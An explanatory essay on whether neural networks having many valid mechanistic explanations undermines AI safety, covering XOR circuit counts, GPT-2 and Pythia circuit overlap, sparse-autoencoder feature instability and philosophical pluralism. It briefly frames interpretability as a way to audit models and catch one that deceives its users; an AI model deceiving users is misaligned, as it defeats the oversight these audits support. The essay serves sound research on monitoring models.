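# Does it matter for AI safety that one network can have several valid mechanistic explanations?

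## What does it mean for a network to have several valid explanations?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by describing its internal workings. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by weights set during training, adds up the results and passes on one number, its activation. Anyone who has the weights can follow every multiplication, but a list of a billion multiplications is of little use. Researchers want a shorter explanation, such as "the network adds numbers by carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, and these forty neurons do the carrying".

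People who work on AI safety hope to use such explanations to audit models before release and to catch a model that deceives its users. Some also want evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. But one behaviour can have several valid explanations, which is inconvenient for all of these uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this in networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. One network with six hidden neurons had tens of thousands of explanations that passed the field's own tests.

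### What an explanation consists of

Méloux and colleagues divide a mechanistic explanation into a "what" and a "where". The what is an algorithm, a series of steps that would produce the behaviour. The where is the part of the network that runs each step. Without the where, an algorithm is only a guess about how the network works, however well it predicts the outputs.

The "where" is usually a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the explanation, produces a given behaviour. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes finding the minimal circuit as the aim of this line of work. The circuit has to be minimal, or close to it, because the complete network reproduces its own behaviour perfectly without explaining it.

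To find out which parts belong in a circuit, researchers intervene by changing an internal activation, either setting it to zero or replacing it with its value on another input, and see how the output changes. The two methods can give very different results. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, zeroed twelve neurons in a small language model and cut its margin in favour of the right answer by 27 percent. Replacing the same neurons' activations with their values from other questions changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model relied on, with no sign that it carried information about the particular question.

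Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reproduces what the network does, under a stated test. (The "stated test" part is easy to forget.) For a circuit the obvious test is to run it without the rest of the network and count the mistakes:

$$\text{circuit error} = \frac{\text{number of test inputs } x \text{ on which } C(x) \neq N(x)}{\text{number of test inputs}}$$

Here N(x) is the output of the whole network on input x, and C(x) is the output of the circuit alone. A circuit with zero error is a perfect circuit on those inputs. The formula compares only outputs, so it doesn't constrain the steps in between.

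### Two recipes for one function

Those steps can differ a lot. Take XOR, or "exclusive or", a function of two inputs A and B that are each 0 or 1. The output is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Engineers build XOR out of simpler logic gates, and they have more than one way to do it:

- The "not both" recipe: (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B). At least one input is on, and they are not both on.
- The "one alone" recipe: (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A). Either A is on alone, or B is on alone.

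| A | B | A OR B | NOT (A AND B) | "Not both" output | A AND NOT B | B AND NOT A | "One alone" output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two output columns are identical, so nobody who sees only inputs and outputs could tell which recipe a machine follows. The middle columns differ. When both inputs are 1, the A OR B gate in the "not both" recipe is on, while every gate in the "one alone" recipe is off.

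A stricter test makes use of those middle columns. Suppose somebody claims that a network follows the "not both" recipe and that a certain neuron holds the step NOT (A AND B). Run the network on the input 0, 1, where that step has the value 1, and write down the neuron's activation. Now run the network on 1, 1 and overwrite the neuron with the number just written down. The same swap on paper leaves A OR B at 1 and changes NOT (A AND B) from 0 to 1, so the recipe's output flips from 0 to 1. If the network's output flips as well, the swap counts as a match. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such swaps that match:

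$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{number of swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output}}{\text{number of swaps tried}}$$

IIA can detect false explanations that ordinary accuracy misses. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a small Boolean network that is right on all four possible inputs but has an IIA of only 81.25 percent. Four inputs make sixteen ordered pairs, and the algorithm has two intermediate steps to swap, so there are 32 swaps, of which six go wrong. IIA is a stricter test than accuracy only because it includes swaps between different inputs. If both runs use the same input, the overwriting changes nothing and IIA equals plain accuracy, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out. Networks that have learned complicated tasks will rarely reach 100 percent, so *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable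 Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) treats IIA as a matter of degree.

### Identifiability

The word for what is at stake here comes from statistics. A statistician often has a model with unknown parameters and wants to recover them from data. The parameters are identifiable if two different settings of them can never predict exactly the same data. In symbols, with P standing for the distribution of the data and θ for the parameters:

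$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta_1 = \theta_2$$

Méloux and colleagues take the idea of identifiability from a 1971 paper by the economist Thomas Rothenberg. Identifiability fails, for example, when a shop with two tills records only its total takings each day. Many pairs of amounts add up to the same total, so the books can't show how much each till took. More days of the same records would not help, but a reading from one till would settle the split for that day.

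In interpretability, explanations take the place of parameters, and tests take the place of data. A fitting explanation is one that passes the stated tests for the behaviour in question. Non-identifiability means that more than one explanation fits.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

The main example in Méloux and colleagues is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. With two inputs and one output, it has 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections, so there are 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, ways to choose which to keep and which to cut. The network is this small so that a computer can try every combination. A language model has far too many parts for that.

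Researchers search for mechanistic explanations in two ways, and the paper uses both. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour (the "where"), then work out what it computes (the "what"). This search yielded 85 perfect circuits, each of which gives the right answer on all four inputs when run alone.

Each of those circuits then needs an interpretation, which assigns a logic gate to every neuron in it. A neuron with fixed weights can be more than one gate, because activations are continuous and gates use only 0 and 1, so somebody has to decide which activations count as "on". For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on, and 1 when both are on. That neuron is an OR gate if every activation above 0.25 counts as on, and an AND gate if the threshold is 0.75 instead.

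Some choices are ruled out because the interpretations of different neurons have to fit together, a requirement Méloux and colleagues call mapping consistency. If the neuron just described is an OR gate, it has the same value for the input 0, 1 as for 1, 1. XOR has different outputs on those two inputs, so some other neuron in the circuit must take different values on them, and any interpretation that leaves this out fails. Even with this requirement, each perfect circuit had 535.8 interpretations on average. With 85 perfect circuits, the network has about 45,500 explanations, each giving a different account of what is computed and where.

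The other way of searching starts with the "what". The researcher writes down an algorithm and then looks for places in the network where its steps could be running, using IIA as the test. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, which are assignments of an algorithm's steps to parts of the network that achieve an IIA of 100 percent and contain nothing superfluous. Swapping activations is a much stricter test than circuit error, but each explanation is tested separately, so two incompatible explanations can both get perfect scores.

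In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, the number of valid explanations grew with the size of the network. As the width of the layers increased from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 on one count and from 8 to 3,700 on another.

Training a network on several tasks at once, by contrast, lowered the counts. A plausible reason is that a network with more tasks has fewer neurons to spare, so fewer subsets of neurons can do any one task alone. This makes it hard to extrapolate to large models, which are much wider but also do many more tasks. The counts still stayed above one, and multiple explanations also remained when the group varied the length of training or added noise to it.

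They also left logic gates behind for MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and there they counted 3,209 circuits that passed.

### How much the counts are worth

These are toy networks, and the numbers deserve some suspicion. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit that gave random yes-or-no answers would get all four right one time in sixteen, and many circuits could pass by chance. The MNIST result helps a little, since images of digits provide many more test inputs and thousands of circuits still passed, but it is a single example, and recognizing handwritten digits is not a hard problem by today's standards.

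A raw count also doesn't measure how different the explanations are. Two circuits that share all their neurons and differ by one connection count as two. If most of the 85 were near-copies of each other, the number would be much less alarming than if they had little in common. The count varies between XOR networks, and a different one in the same paper has 59 perfect circuits.

The number of valid explanations depends on both the network and the test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper from the same group in Grenoble, makes this explicit. Whether an explanation is unique depends on which questions the test asks, which explanations it allows, and how the researcher scores a mismatch. Adding questions to a test can shrink the set of explanations that answer all of them exactly, but can never enlarge it. So the claim "this network has 45,500 explanations" holds only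 for the four inputs, the permitted logic gates and the pass mark used in the test.

On the other hand, the toy experiments required perfect explanations, while work on real models has to accept a lower standard, which more candidates will meet, all else equal. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour. Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports circuits in such models that perform a task well and share very little structure, so the problem also occurs outside toy networks.

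### Three meanings of "several"

People who hear that a network has several valid explanations tend to picture one situation, and they do not all picture the same one.

Sometimes the explanations are at different levels. A cake rises because the baker added baking powder, and it rises because an acid and a carbonate react and give off gas. Both statements are true. Similarly, we can describe a network as computing XOR, as an OR gate and a NAND gate feeding an AND gate, or as eighteen weights with particular values. If the middle description is correct, all of them are, so choosing between them is only a matter of convenience.

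Redundancy is a property of the network itself, which contains several pathways that can each produce the behaviour. A twin-engined aircraft, for example, can stay in the air on either engine. An inspector who shut down each engine in turn would see the plane keep flying, but would be wrong to conclude that neither engine does anything. Language models also have redundant parts. Yavuz found non-overlapping groups of neurons that could each change a model's answer, and cites earlier work on backup components that take over when researchers disable the usual ones. The full explanation of such a network mentions every pathway. An explanation that mentions only one is incomplete, but it is false only if it claims there are no others.

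Underdetermination is different because the explanations contradict each other and the available evidence does not settle which is true. For example, two people look at a wall clock, and one thinks a spring drives it while the other thinks a battery does. Both explanations describe the clock at the same level and fit how the hands move, but at most one is right. They could settle the matter by opening the back.

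Redundancy and underdetermination are easy to confuse in practice, because in both cases several circuits pass the same tests, but the remedies differ. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a richer set of interventions for redundancy, where the network has more than one sufficient cause, and tighter limits on the permitted explanations for underdetermination, where the explanations are too flexible. Neither remedy is sure to work. The paper describes a case with two minimal explanations that are mirror images of each other, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either one.

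The XOR results include both compatible and conflicting explanations. "This circuit can compute XOR alone" may well be true of all 85 circuits at once. They conflict only when each is also claimed to be the part the network really uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists this step from a sufficient pathway to a necessary one among the field's common gaps between evidence and claim. The interpretations are harder to reconcile. "This neuron is an OR gate" and "this neuron is an AND gate" are claims about the same neuron at the same level, and both pass the tests. Researchers can see every weight and activation, but they have no rule for deciding where "on" begins.

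Méloux and colleagues suggest that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, but that the lack of one is a problem for someone who wants to understand it. They do not conclude that interpretability has failed. Safety work involves all three aims, and people disagree about whether it needs a unique explanation. Some think non-identifiability is ordinary explanatory pluralism, of the kind long accepted in biology and physics, and that safety work can accept it too. Others think that auditing, deception detection and safety cases need the one true mechanism, so non-identifiability makes them unworkable.

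## Do the competing explanations of a language model describe one computation or several?

Suppose two researchers each extract a circuit from the same language model, and both circuits pass the tests but share few connections. The circuits may be partial descriptions of one computation, each capturing different parts of it. If so, the number of circuits reflects only how the researchers described the computation, and an auditor could work from either one. But the circuits may instead reach the answer in different ways. If each researcher then claims to have found how the model does the task, at least one of them is wrong about the network.

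We can better test whether competing explanations describe one computation or several by checking if one circuit can replace another. Counting circuits, as Méloux and colleagues did in toy networks, can't distinguish the two cases.

### From spare parts to separate circuits

Researchers knew that language models have backup components before anyone counted the circuits that could explain a behavior. In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, Mary, to a few attention heads, which are components that move information from one word position to another. When they disabled those heads, other heads that had been mostly idle took over. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation, which they called the Hydra effect.

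Removing a component can make it look less important than it is, because other components can compensate for its loss. This self-repair is a form of redundancy, though, so it is compatible with a single full explanation.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* makes a more radical claim, that one task has many circuits, none of them privileged. The method searches GPT-2's roughly 32,500 connections for a small subset that does the task with all the others set to zero. It then searches again, with a penalty for reusing connections it has already found. On the Mary-and-John task, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both with perfect accuracy. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of the distinct connections in the two circuits. The overlap was between 5 and 11 percent on eight other benchmarks. After twenty searches on the Mary-and-John task, only 11 connections appeared in every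 circuit.

The 11 connections that appear in all twenty circuits deserve more attention than their number suggests. A connection that each search had an 80 percent chance of finding would appear in all twenty only about one time in a hundred, and twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no connection common to all of them. The 11 connections alone were also enough to get over 90 percent of the answers right, so they look a lot like a shared core.

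The paper disputes this. It reduces the core to three connections that reach 86.7 percent accuracy alone. None of them is indispensable, since removing any one from the full model barely lowers accuracy, but removing any two cuts it to about 31 percent. When the search could not use any of the three, it found no good circuit for the whole task, though it found good circuits for each of the task's two name orders separately.

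A circuit can also behave differently alone than it does inside the model. The three-connection circuit runs from the input through one processing layer and one attention head to the output. An attention head normally receives signals that steer it towards particular words, but this one receives none, so it must weigh all the earlier words equally. The main difference left between the names is probably that John occurs twice and Mary once. Counting names is a good shortcut for this task, but GPT-2 probably does more than that.

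The paper's theoretical argument leaves the same gap. A model's preference for one name is roughly a sum of contributions from many connections. With so many connections, a great many subsets must have nearly the same total, just as many different handfuls of coins from a large jar are worth five pounds. This explains why the circuits exist, but it gives no reason to think the model has a separate mechanism for each.

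A stricter test also made the circuits more alike. With another search method, the lowest overlap between any two Mary-and-John circuits was 6 percent when they only had to choose the right name. It rose to 34 percent when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether circuits that look different also work differently. Niu also worked on *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, although the two papers support different conclusions. In the task, the model receives five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and has to predict the target. The words' meanings don't matter, so the same procedure works for common and rare words.

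The group sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition mixed the bands in their natural proportions. The group used five Pythia models, which have public training data and range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A program called ACDC extracted each circuit by going through the connections one at a time and replacing each signal with the one from a scrambled input. If the output hardly changed, ACDC dropped the connection. The group did three runs for each model and condition, with fresh words each time, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits.

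The circuits initially seemed specialized, as if the model had separate machinery for rare words. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger than circuits for common words. In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands shared only 37 percent of their combined connections. Its circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92 percent on more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 72 percent on rarer words.

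One reason for doubt is that repeating the extraction within a single band gave circuits that differed almost as much, with an overlap of 38.5 percent. The group then took the connections found in all five conditions, added those unique to one band, and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the condition the connections came from}}$$

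If the added connections were specialized for rare words, they would help little with common ones, and the ratio of the gain on the other conditions to the gain on the original condition would be well below 1. In the largest model, the gain was 75.6 percentage points on the original condition and 73.3 on the others, a ratio of 0.97. The lowest ratio was 0.81, in the smallest model. Adding the same number of random connections to the largest model's core gained only one percentage point, so the chosen connections were useful, but they weren't specialized for rare words.

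The circuits also had a common core, but finding it depended on how many conditions a connection had to appear in to count. In the largest model, the connections present in all five conditions recovered only 14 percent of the full circuit's accuracy. Those present in at least three recovered at least 99 percent of that accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. ACDC often drops a useful connection because another can serve the same function, so requiring a connection to appear in all five conditions excludes some that most of the circuits contain.

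The universal core (the connections found in all five conditions) includes much of the copying mechanism that earlier researchers had identified. In this mechanism, some attention heads attend to the preceding word, and others, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what came next. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the induction pattern were part of the universal core.

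In another experiment, Bayat Makou and colleagues used the full model instead of the extracted circuits. They took its internal state at the last word of one prompt and inserted it into a run on another prompt. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the output followed the inserted state at least 94 percent of the time. The success rate for swaps between rare and common words was within 0.4 percentage points of the rate for swaps within a frequency band. The researchers call the mismatch between different-looking circuits and interchangeable behaviour "phantom specialization".

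### Why the usual scoring hides the effect

Many studies score circuits at source level, meaning that if a circuit includes one connection from a component, the test leaves all of that component's outgoing connections working. Edge-level scoring keeps only the connections in the circuit.

Suppose someone claims that an office sends its orders to the warehouse over one particular phone line. A fair test would cut the office's other lines. Source-level scoring leaves all of the office's lines open, so the orders get through even if the claim is wrong.

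In the largest Pythia model, the universal core scored about 12 percent at edge level and about 97 percent at source level. An incomplete circuit can therefore seem complete when tested at source level. Circuits that list different connections from the same components also become identical in this test, so a researcher would not notice that there were several.

### Could the tests have missed a real difference?

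To check that their methods could find separate mechanisms where they exist, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small networks to follow two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt showed which rule applied. Under one rule, the network had to copy a word from the prompt. Under the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of those, disabling attention heads damaged copying but not the memorized answers, while disabling the MLP layers, the other main type of component, did the reverse. This showed, without any circuit extraction, that the six networks had two mechanisms.

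The extraction procedure found the difference in all six. Repeated circuits for the same rule shared 79 percent of their connections, compared with 21 percent for circuits for different rules. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06, so connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

This is good evidence that the copying result is not just a failure to look hard enough. But the result covers only copying, which the group acknowledges has only one mechanism to find, and multiple explanations may be most likely to be harmless for simple tasks. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper on small networks trained on Boolean functions, reports that simpler tasks reduced networks to one causal pathway with increasingly redundant circuits. Wider hidden layers increased the number of equivalent circuits, while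 training methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly related to uniqueness.

Results were similar on a second task, in which the Pythia models had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject despite a distracting noun in between. Transfer efficiency between the length-matched bands was 0.94 to 0.99, and connections found in most conditions again recovered nearly all the accuracy. Rare-word circuits no longer tended to be larger, so that difference was probably specific to the copying task.

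The tests could have missed some differences. ACDC keeps or drops a connection for every word position at once, so two bands that used the same connection at different positions would look alike. The circuits also treat each component as a unit and leave out what happens inside it. The transfer test might miss an advantage smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

The experiments also don't establish whether the model is redundant, with several independent routes for copying, or has one broad route from which ACDC selects different sufficient parts. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that their results fit both possibilities, and that distinguishing them would require targeted removal of several circuits. An auditor could ignore this question when predicting copying but not when trying to disable it, because removing one route might leave another intact.

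### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz examines the question at the level of individual neurons, starting from a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, on a model with 32 billion parameters. The model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but after Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, it answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers made little difference. The group mattered, but the demonstration didn't show whether the model needed all 18 neurons, or whether removing a different group would have had the same effect.

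Yavuz tested all 4,096 (2<sup>12</sup>) subsets of a group of twelve neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using questions that take two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", for example, the model must identify Simba and then Scar. Yavuz also ran the models on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and copied the activations of twelve selected neurons into the run on the full question. This shifted the model's preference to the intermediate answer in 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Copying the activations of twelve random neurons never produced this shift.

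Flipping an answer rarely required all twelve neurons. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest group that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. For some questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. This was true of 3 of the 10 questions whose answers the full group could flip in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

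This is a mild form of redundancy. The neurons' effects were nearly additive, like the pushes of people moving a stalled car. If any four strong people can move it, two separate teams of four might each succeed.

Non-overlapping groups were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, perhaps because a smaller group can flip a less certain answer, just as fewer people can push a lighter car. Yavuz found them in 13 of 15 low-confidence cases and 4 of 13 high-confidence ones, but chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data. Yavuz also measured the flips by the model's relative scores for two words, and did not check the non-overlapping groups by letting the models write out their answers.

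Yavuz's other study shows a worse problem than redundancy. In that study, zeroing twelve neurons hurt the model, but swapping in their values from other questions did not. The questions were about capital cities, and the group passed the usual checks. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, the selected neurons' effects added up almost perfectly, and the group also worked on rephrased and new questions. A researcher who stopped at these checks might well conclude that the neurons store facts about capitals.

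But the swaps did not support the claim that the neurons hold information about Paris. That explanation would be mistaken, or at least unsupported, however many other valid circuits the model had. Similarly, the supposed rare-word circuits in Pythia do copy words, but the label "for rare words" is wrong. In both cases a better control exposed the mistake, without the need to find a unique circuit first.

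### Features that depend on the random seed

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers describe networks in terms of features instead. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that is supposed to correspond to one recognizable property, such as text being in French. The standard tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary, using only a few entries at a time:

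$$h \approx b + z_1e_1 + z_2e_2 + \dots + z_Fe_F, \qquad \text{with most } z_i = 0$$

Here h is the list of activations, b is a fixed offset, each e is a feature in the dictionary, and each z is the strength of that feature on the current input. Some researchers hope to list all of a model's features and use that list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. This check would work only if the list of features were more than an accident of training.

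Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if the other autoencoder had a close match for it. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of them. Two with about 33,000 features each, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent. Even with nine seeds, about 35 percent of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features had sensible interpretations.

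Dictionary size also affects which features a sparse autoencoder finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features "canonical" if it is unique and complete and its features can't be broken down further. They moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and found that some added new information, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. But larger dictionaries also merged simple features into compound ones. One feature for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Similarly, a small dictionary might describe coloured shapes with three colours and three shapes, while a large one has nine entries such as "blue square". Both descriptions are accurate, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

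The differences between seeds may be less serious than the percentages suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 with dictionaries of about 16,000 features. About half the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about a tenth reappeared in at most 5 percent. Deleting unstable features did much less damage to the model's predictions than deleting stable ones, even with four times as many deleted to allow for how rarely they are active. (That is an average over ordinary text, so it is little comfort to anyone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour.)

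The unstable features also fell within much the same region of activation space from one seed to the next. Autoencoders trained with different seeds may therefore be describing the same region using different sets of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. They also found the plane, but the features they placed in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true ones poorly.

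In that experiment, true features existed, but the autoencoders could not identify them. If a safety claim depended on one of those 20 features, calling the differences a harmless choice of grid would therefore be too generous. A claim about the whole plane would be better supported. The group does not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. Longer training did not remove the problem, as about 8 percent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens of text.

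Agreement between seeds turned out to be a useful check. When the group trained autoencoders on an untrained version of GPT-2 with random weights, automatic interpretation could still give the features high scores, but most of the stable features disappeared.

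## When are two explanations of one system compatible?

Biologists and physicists have long accepted that one system can have several explanations. Many philosophers of science have concluded that demanding a single correct explanation is a mistake, and anyone who thinks non-identifiability is harmless can draw on their work. How much of that work applies to neural networks depends on why the explanations differ.

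### Levels, and one function with many mechanisms

The least controversial reason two explanations can be compatible is that they describe the system at different levels. The neuroscientist David Marr, who worked on this with Tomaso Poggio in the 1970s, distinguished what a machine computes from the procedure it follows and the hardware that runs the procedure. For example, a cash register adds up prices, but it may work in decimal or in binary, and it may contain cogs or transistors. One person can say that it adds and another that it has cogs in it without disagreeing.

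Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, describes levels as mechanisms nested inside other mechanisms. A brain circuit works because its neurons fire, and a neuron fires because channels in its membrane open and close. We can ask how the parts work at each level, and no level's mechanism is more real than another's.

The same high-level description can also fit systems that work differently at the physical level. For example, a "copy" command runs on many kinds of hardware, although no single physical process occurs in all of them (*Multiple Realizability*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). This is called multiple realizability, which Endicott's *Multiple Realizability* (2005) explains as variability in the mechanism and materials from which a type of thing can be made.

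Hilary Putnam used multiple realizability in the 1960s to argue that mental states are not identical to brain states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* presents his argument with two premises. The first is that different physical kinds can realize at least some mental kinds. For example, a human and an octopus can both be in pain, even though their nervous systems are very different. The second is that if several physical kinds can realize a mental kind, it can't be identical to any one of them. Therefore, at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

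Jerry Fodor extended this in 1974 to sciences such as economics. Money can be coins, notes or entries in a database, so a law about money is hard to restate as a law about metal or paper. Fodor concluded that the higher-level sciences do not reduce to physics. Sober (1999) criticizes that conclusion in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, but someone who rejects Fodor's conclusion can still think that "copy" is a good description of what a computer is doing.

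### Pluralism

Pluralists think explanations can differ in more than their level. In *Scientific Pluralism* (2006), Stephen Kellert, Helen Longino and Kenneth Waters argue that some phenomena may need several accounts that nobody can merge into one, and that scientists should not assume in advance that a single account is possible. Angela Potochnik thinks several accounts are needed because the world is too complicated to describe without simplifying, and the right simplification depends on what a scientist wants to know. Sandra Mitchell, who works on biology, argues that scientists often need several models that cut across each other, each built for a different aim, but she puts more emphasis on the need to integrate them.

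Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism offers another way to handle rival theories. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes it, the view holds that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that everything they claim about observable phenomena is true. Their other claims needn't be true. Newton believed that the universe as a whole was at rest, but his laws predict the same observations if it is drifting at a constant speed, so a physicist can use them to predict an eclipse without taking a view on the drift.

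This would allow an engineer to accept a circuit because it predicts a neural network's outputs, without believing that the network uses that circuit to produce them. Méloux and colleagues cite van Fraassen when they discuss this pragmatic attitude.

### Against the One True Decomposition

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply pluralism to networks. They object to the assumption that a network has one natural set of parts, regardless of what anyone wants to explain. Researchers often imply this with phrases such as "ground truth network features" or "carving neural networks at their joints".

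Their main example is feature splitting, in which features break up into narrower ones as a sparse autoencoder's dictionary grows. Nobody has a principled way of deciding which dictionary has the right features. This looks like a failure if there is one true list of features. If there isn't, choosing between dictionaries is like choosing whether to count species or genera in zoology, and is about as worrying.

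Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in a given context. One set of parts may be best for controlling outputs and another for detecting deception. They say that interpretability researchers sometimes already assume this, and that stating the assumption openly would help distinguish real obstacles from by-products of the chosen decomposition.

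The argument is convincing for feature splitting, where the decompositions differ in how fine-grained they are. It is less convincing for the autoencoders of Paulo and Belrose, which differed only in their random seed. Neither seed gives a finer description, and nobody chose a seed to suit a purpose. The argument against a One True Decomposition covers every case of non-identifiability only if no level is privileged and no description within a level is better than another, and the first claim does not imply the second.

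Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, agree that how opaque a system is depends on what somebody wants to know about it. But they think explanations made for particular contexts are too narrow for safety, which requires knowing how a system's parts work together so that people can anticipate what it will do with new inputs. The two papers differ on how much a good explanation has to cover, though both tie explanations to purposes.

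### Does the argument transfer to neural networks?

Multiple realizability is the easiest part of this literature to misapply. It means that many mechanisms can carry out one function, whereas non-identifiability means that many descriptions fit one network. Suppose two bakeries make identical loaves, one with a gas oven and the other with an electric one. This shows that there is more than one way to bake a loaf, but it doesn't support the claim that the first bakery's oven is both gas and electric, or that it doesn't matter which it is.

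If anything, multiple realizability makes it harder to infer a network's mechanism from its behaviour. When only one mechanism can produce a behaviour, seeing the behaviour is enough to identify the mechanism. The more mechanisms can produce it, the less we can tell from the behaviour which one a particular network has. Williams and colleagues note that this is a common motivation for looking inside networks.

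The pluralist's appeal to different purposes and levels faces another difficulty: Méloux and colleagues designed their study to exclude it. They discuss the same pluralist literature and accept that explanations often coexist because they have different goals or simplify in different ways. But they held both fixed, counting only explanations of the same input-output behaviour found with the same strategy. They also excluded mere relabelling, such as swapping 0 and 1 on a gate. So it would be wrong to dismiss their tens of thousands of explanations as one explanation described at different levels.

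Their definition of "incompatible" is broad, however. It excludes explanations that differ only in level, but it covers any two that share a goal and strategy and either propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. If a redundant network runs one algorithm in two places, two explanations that each mention one place are incompatible under this definition, though both could be true.

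Neural networks also differ from most of the systems philosophers of science discuss. Arguments about underdetermination in physics usually concern things nobody can observe, such as the absolute motion of the universe. A researcher with a network's weights can observe everything at the lowest level. Two people can therefore agree on every number that goes into and out of a neuron but disagree about the higher-level description, such as whether the neuron is an OR gate.

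This helps the pluralist a little, since no facts are hidden. But people can still be wrong about things they can observe. A summary of a novel can misstate the plot even though every word is available to check.

### Translation

One way to show that two explanations are compatible is to translate each into the other. Physics has a well-known example. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with x for its distance from the resting point and v for its velocity. The Lagrangian approach starts from the difference between energy of motion and energy stored in the spring, and the Hamiltonian approach starts from their sum:

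$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2 \qquad\qquad H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$$

The Hamiltonian version uses the momentum p instead of the velocity v. The two versions are related by p = mv and H = pv − L, and translating one into the other takes a couple of lines. Both give the same law of motion, in which the force on the weight is −kx, so no experiment on the spring could favour one over the other.

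Even here, people disagree about what the translation proves. Méloux and colleagues cite the two formulations as an example of theories that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Others would call them one theory in two notations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes a similar dispute about two theories of gravity, one with a gravitational field and one that replaces the field with curved spacetime. John Norton argues that these are also one theory in two notations. According to the notes, treating rival theories as one requires strong assumptions about how scientific terms get their meaning, and there may be no common formulation that keeps only what the rivals share.

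Translating L into H also requires recovering the velocity from the momentum. This is easy for a spring, where one just divides by m, but it fails for some other systems, and physicists then need additional methods.

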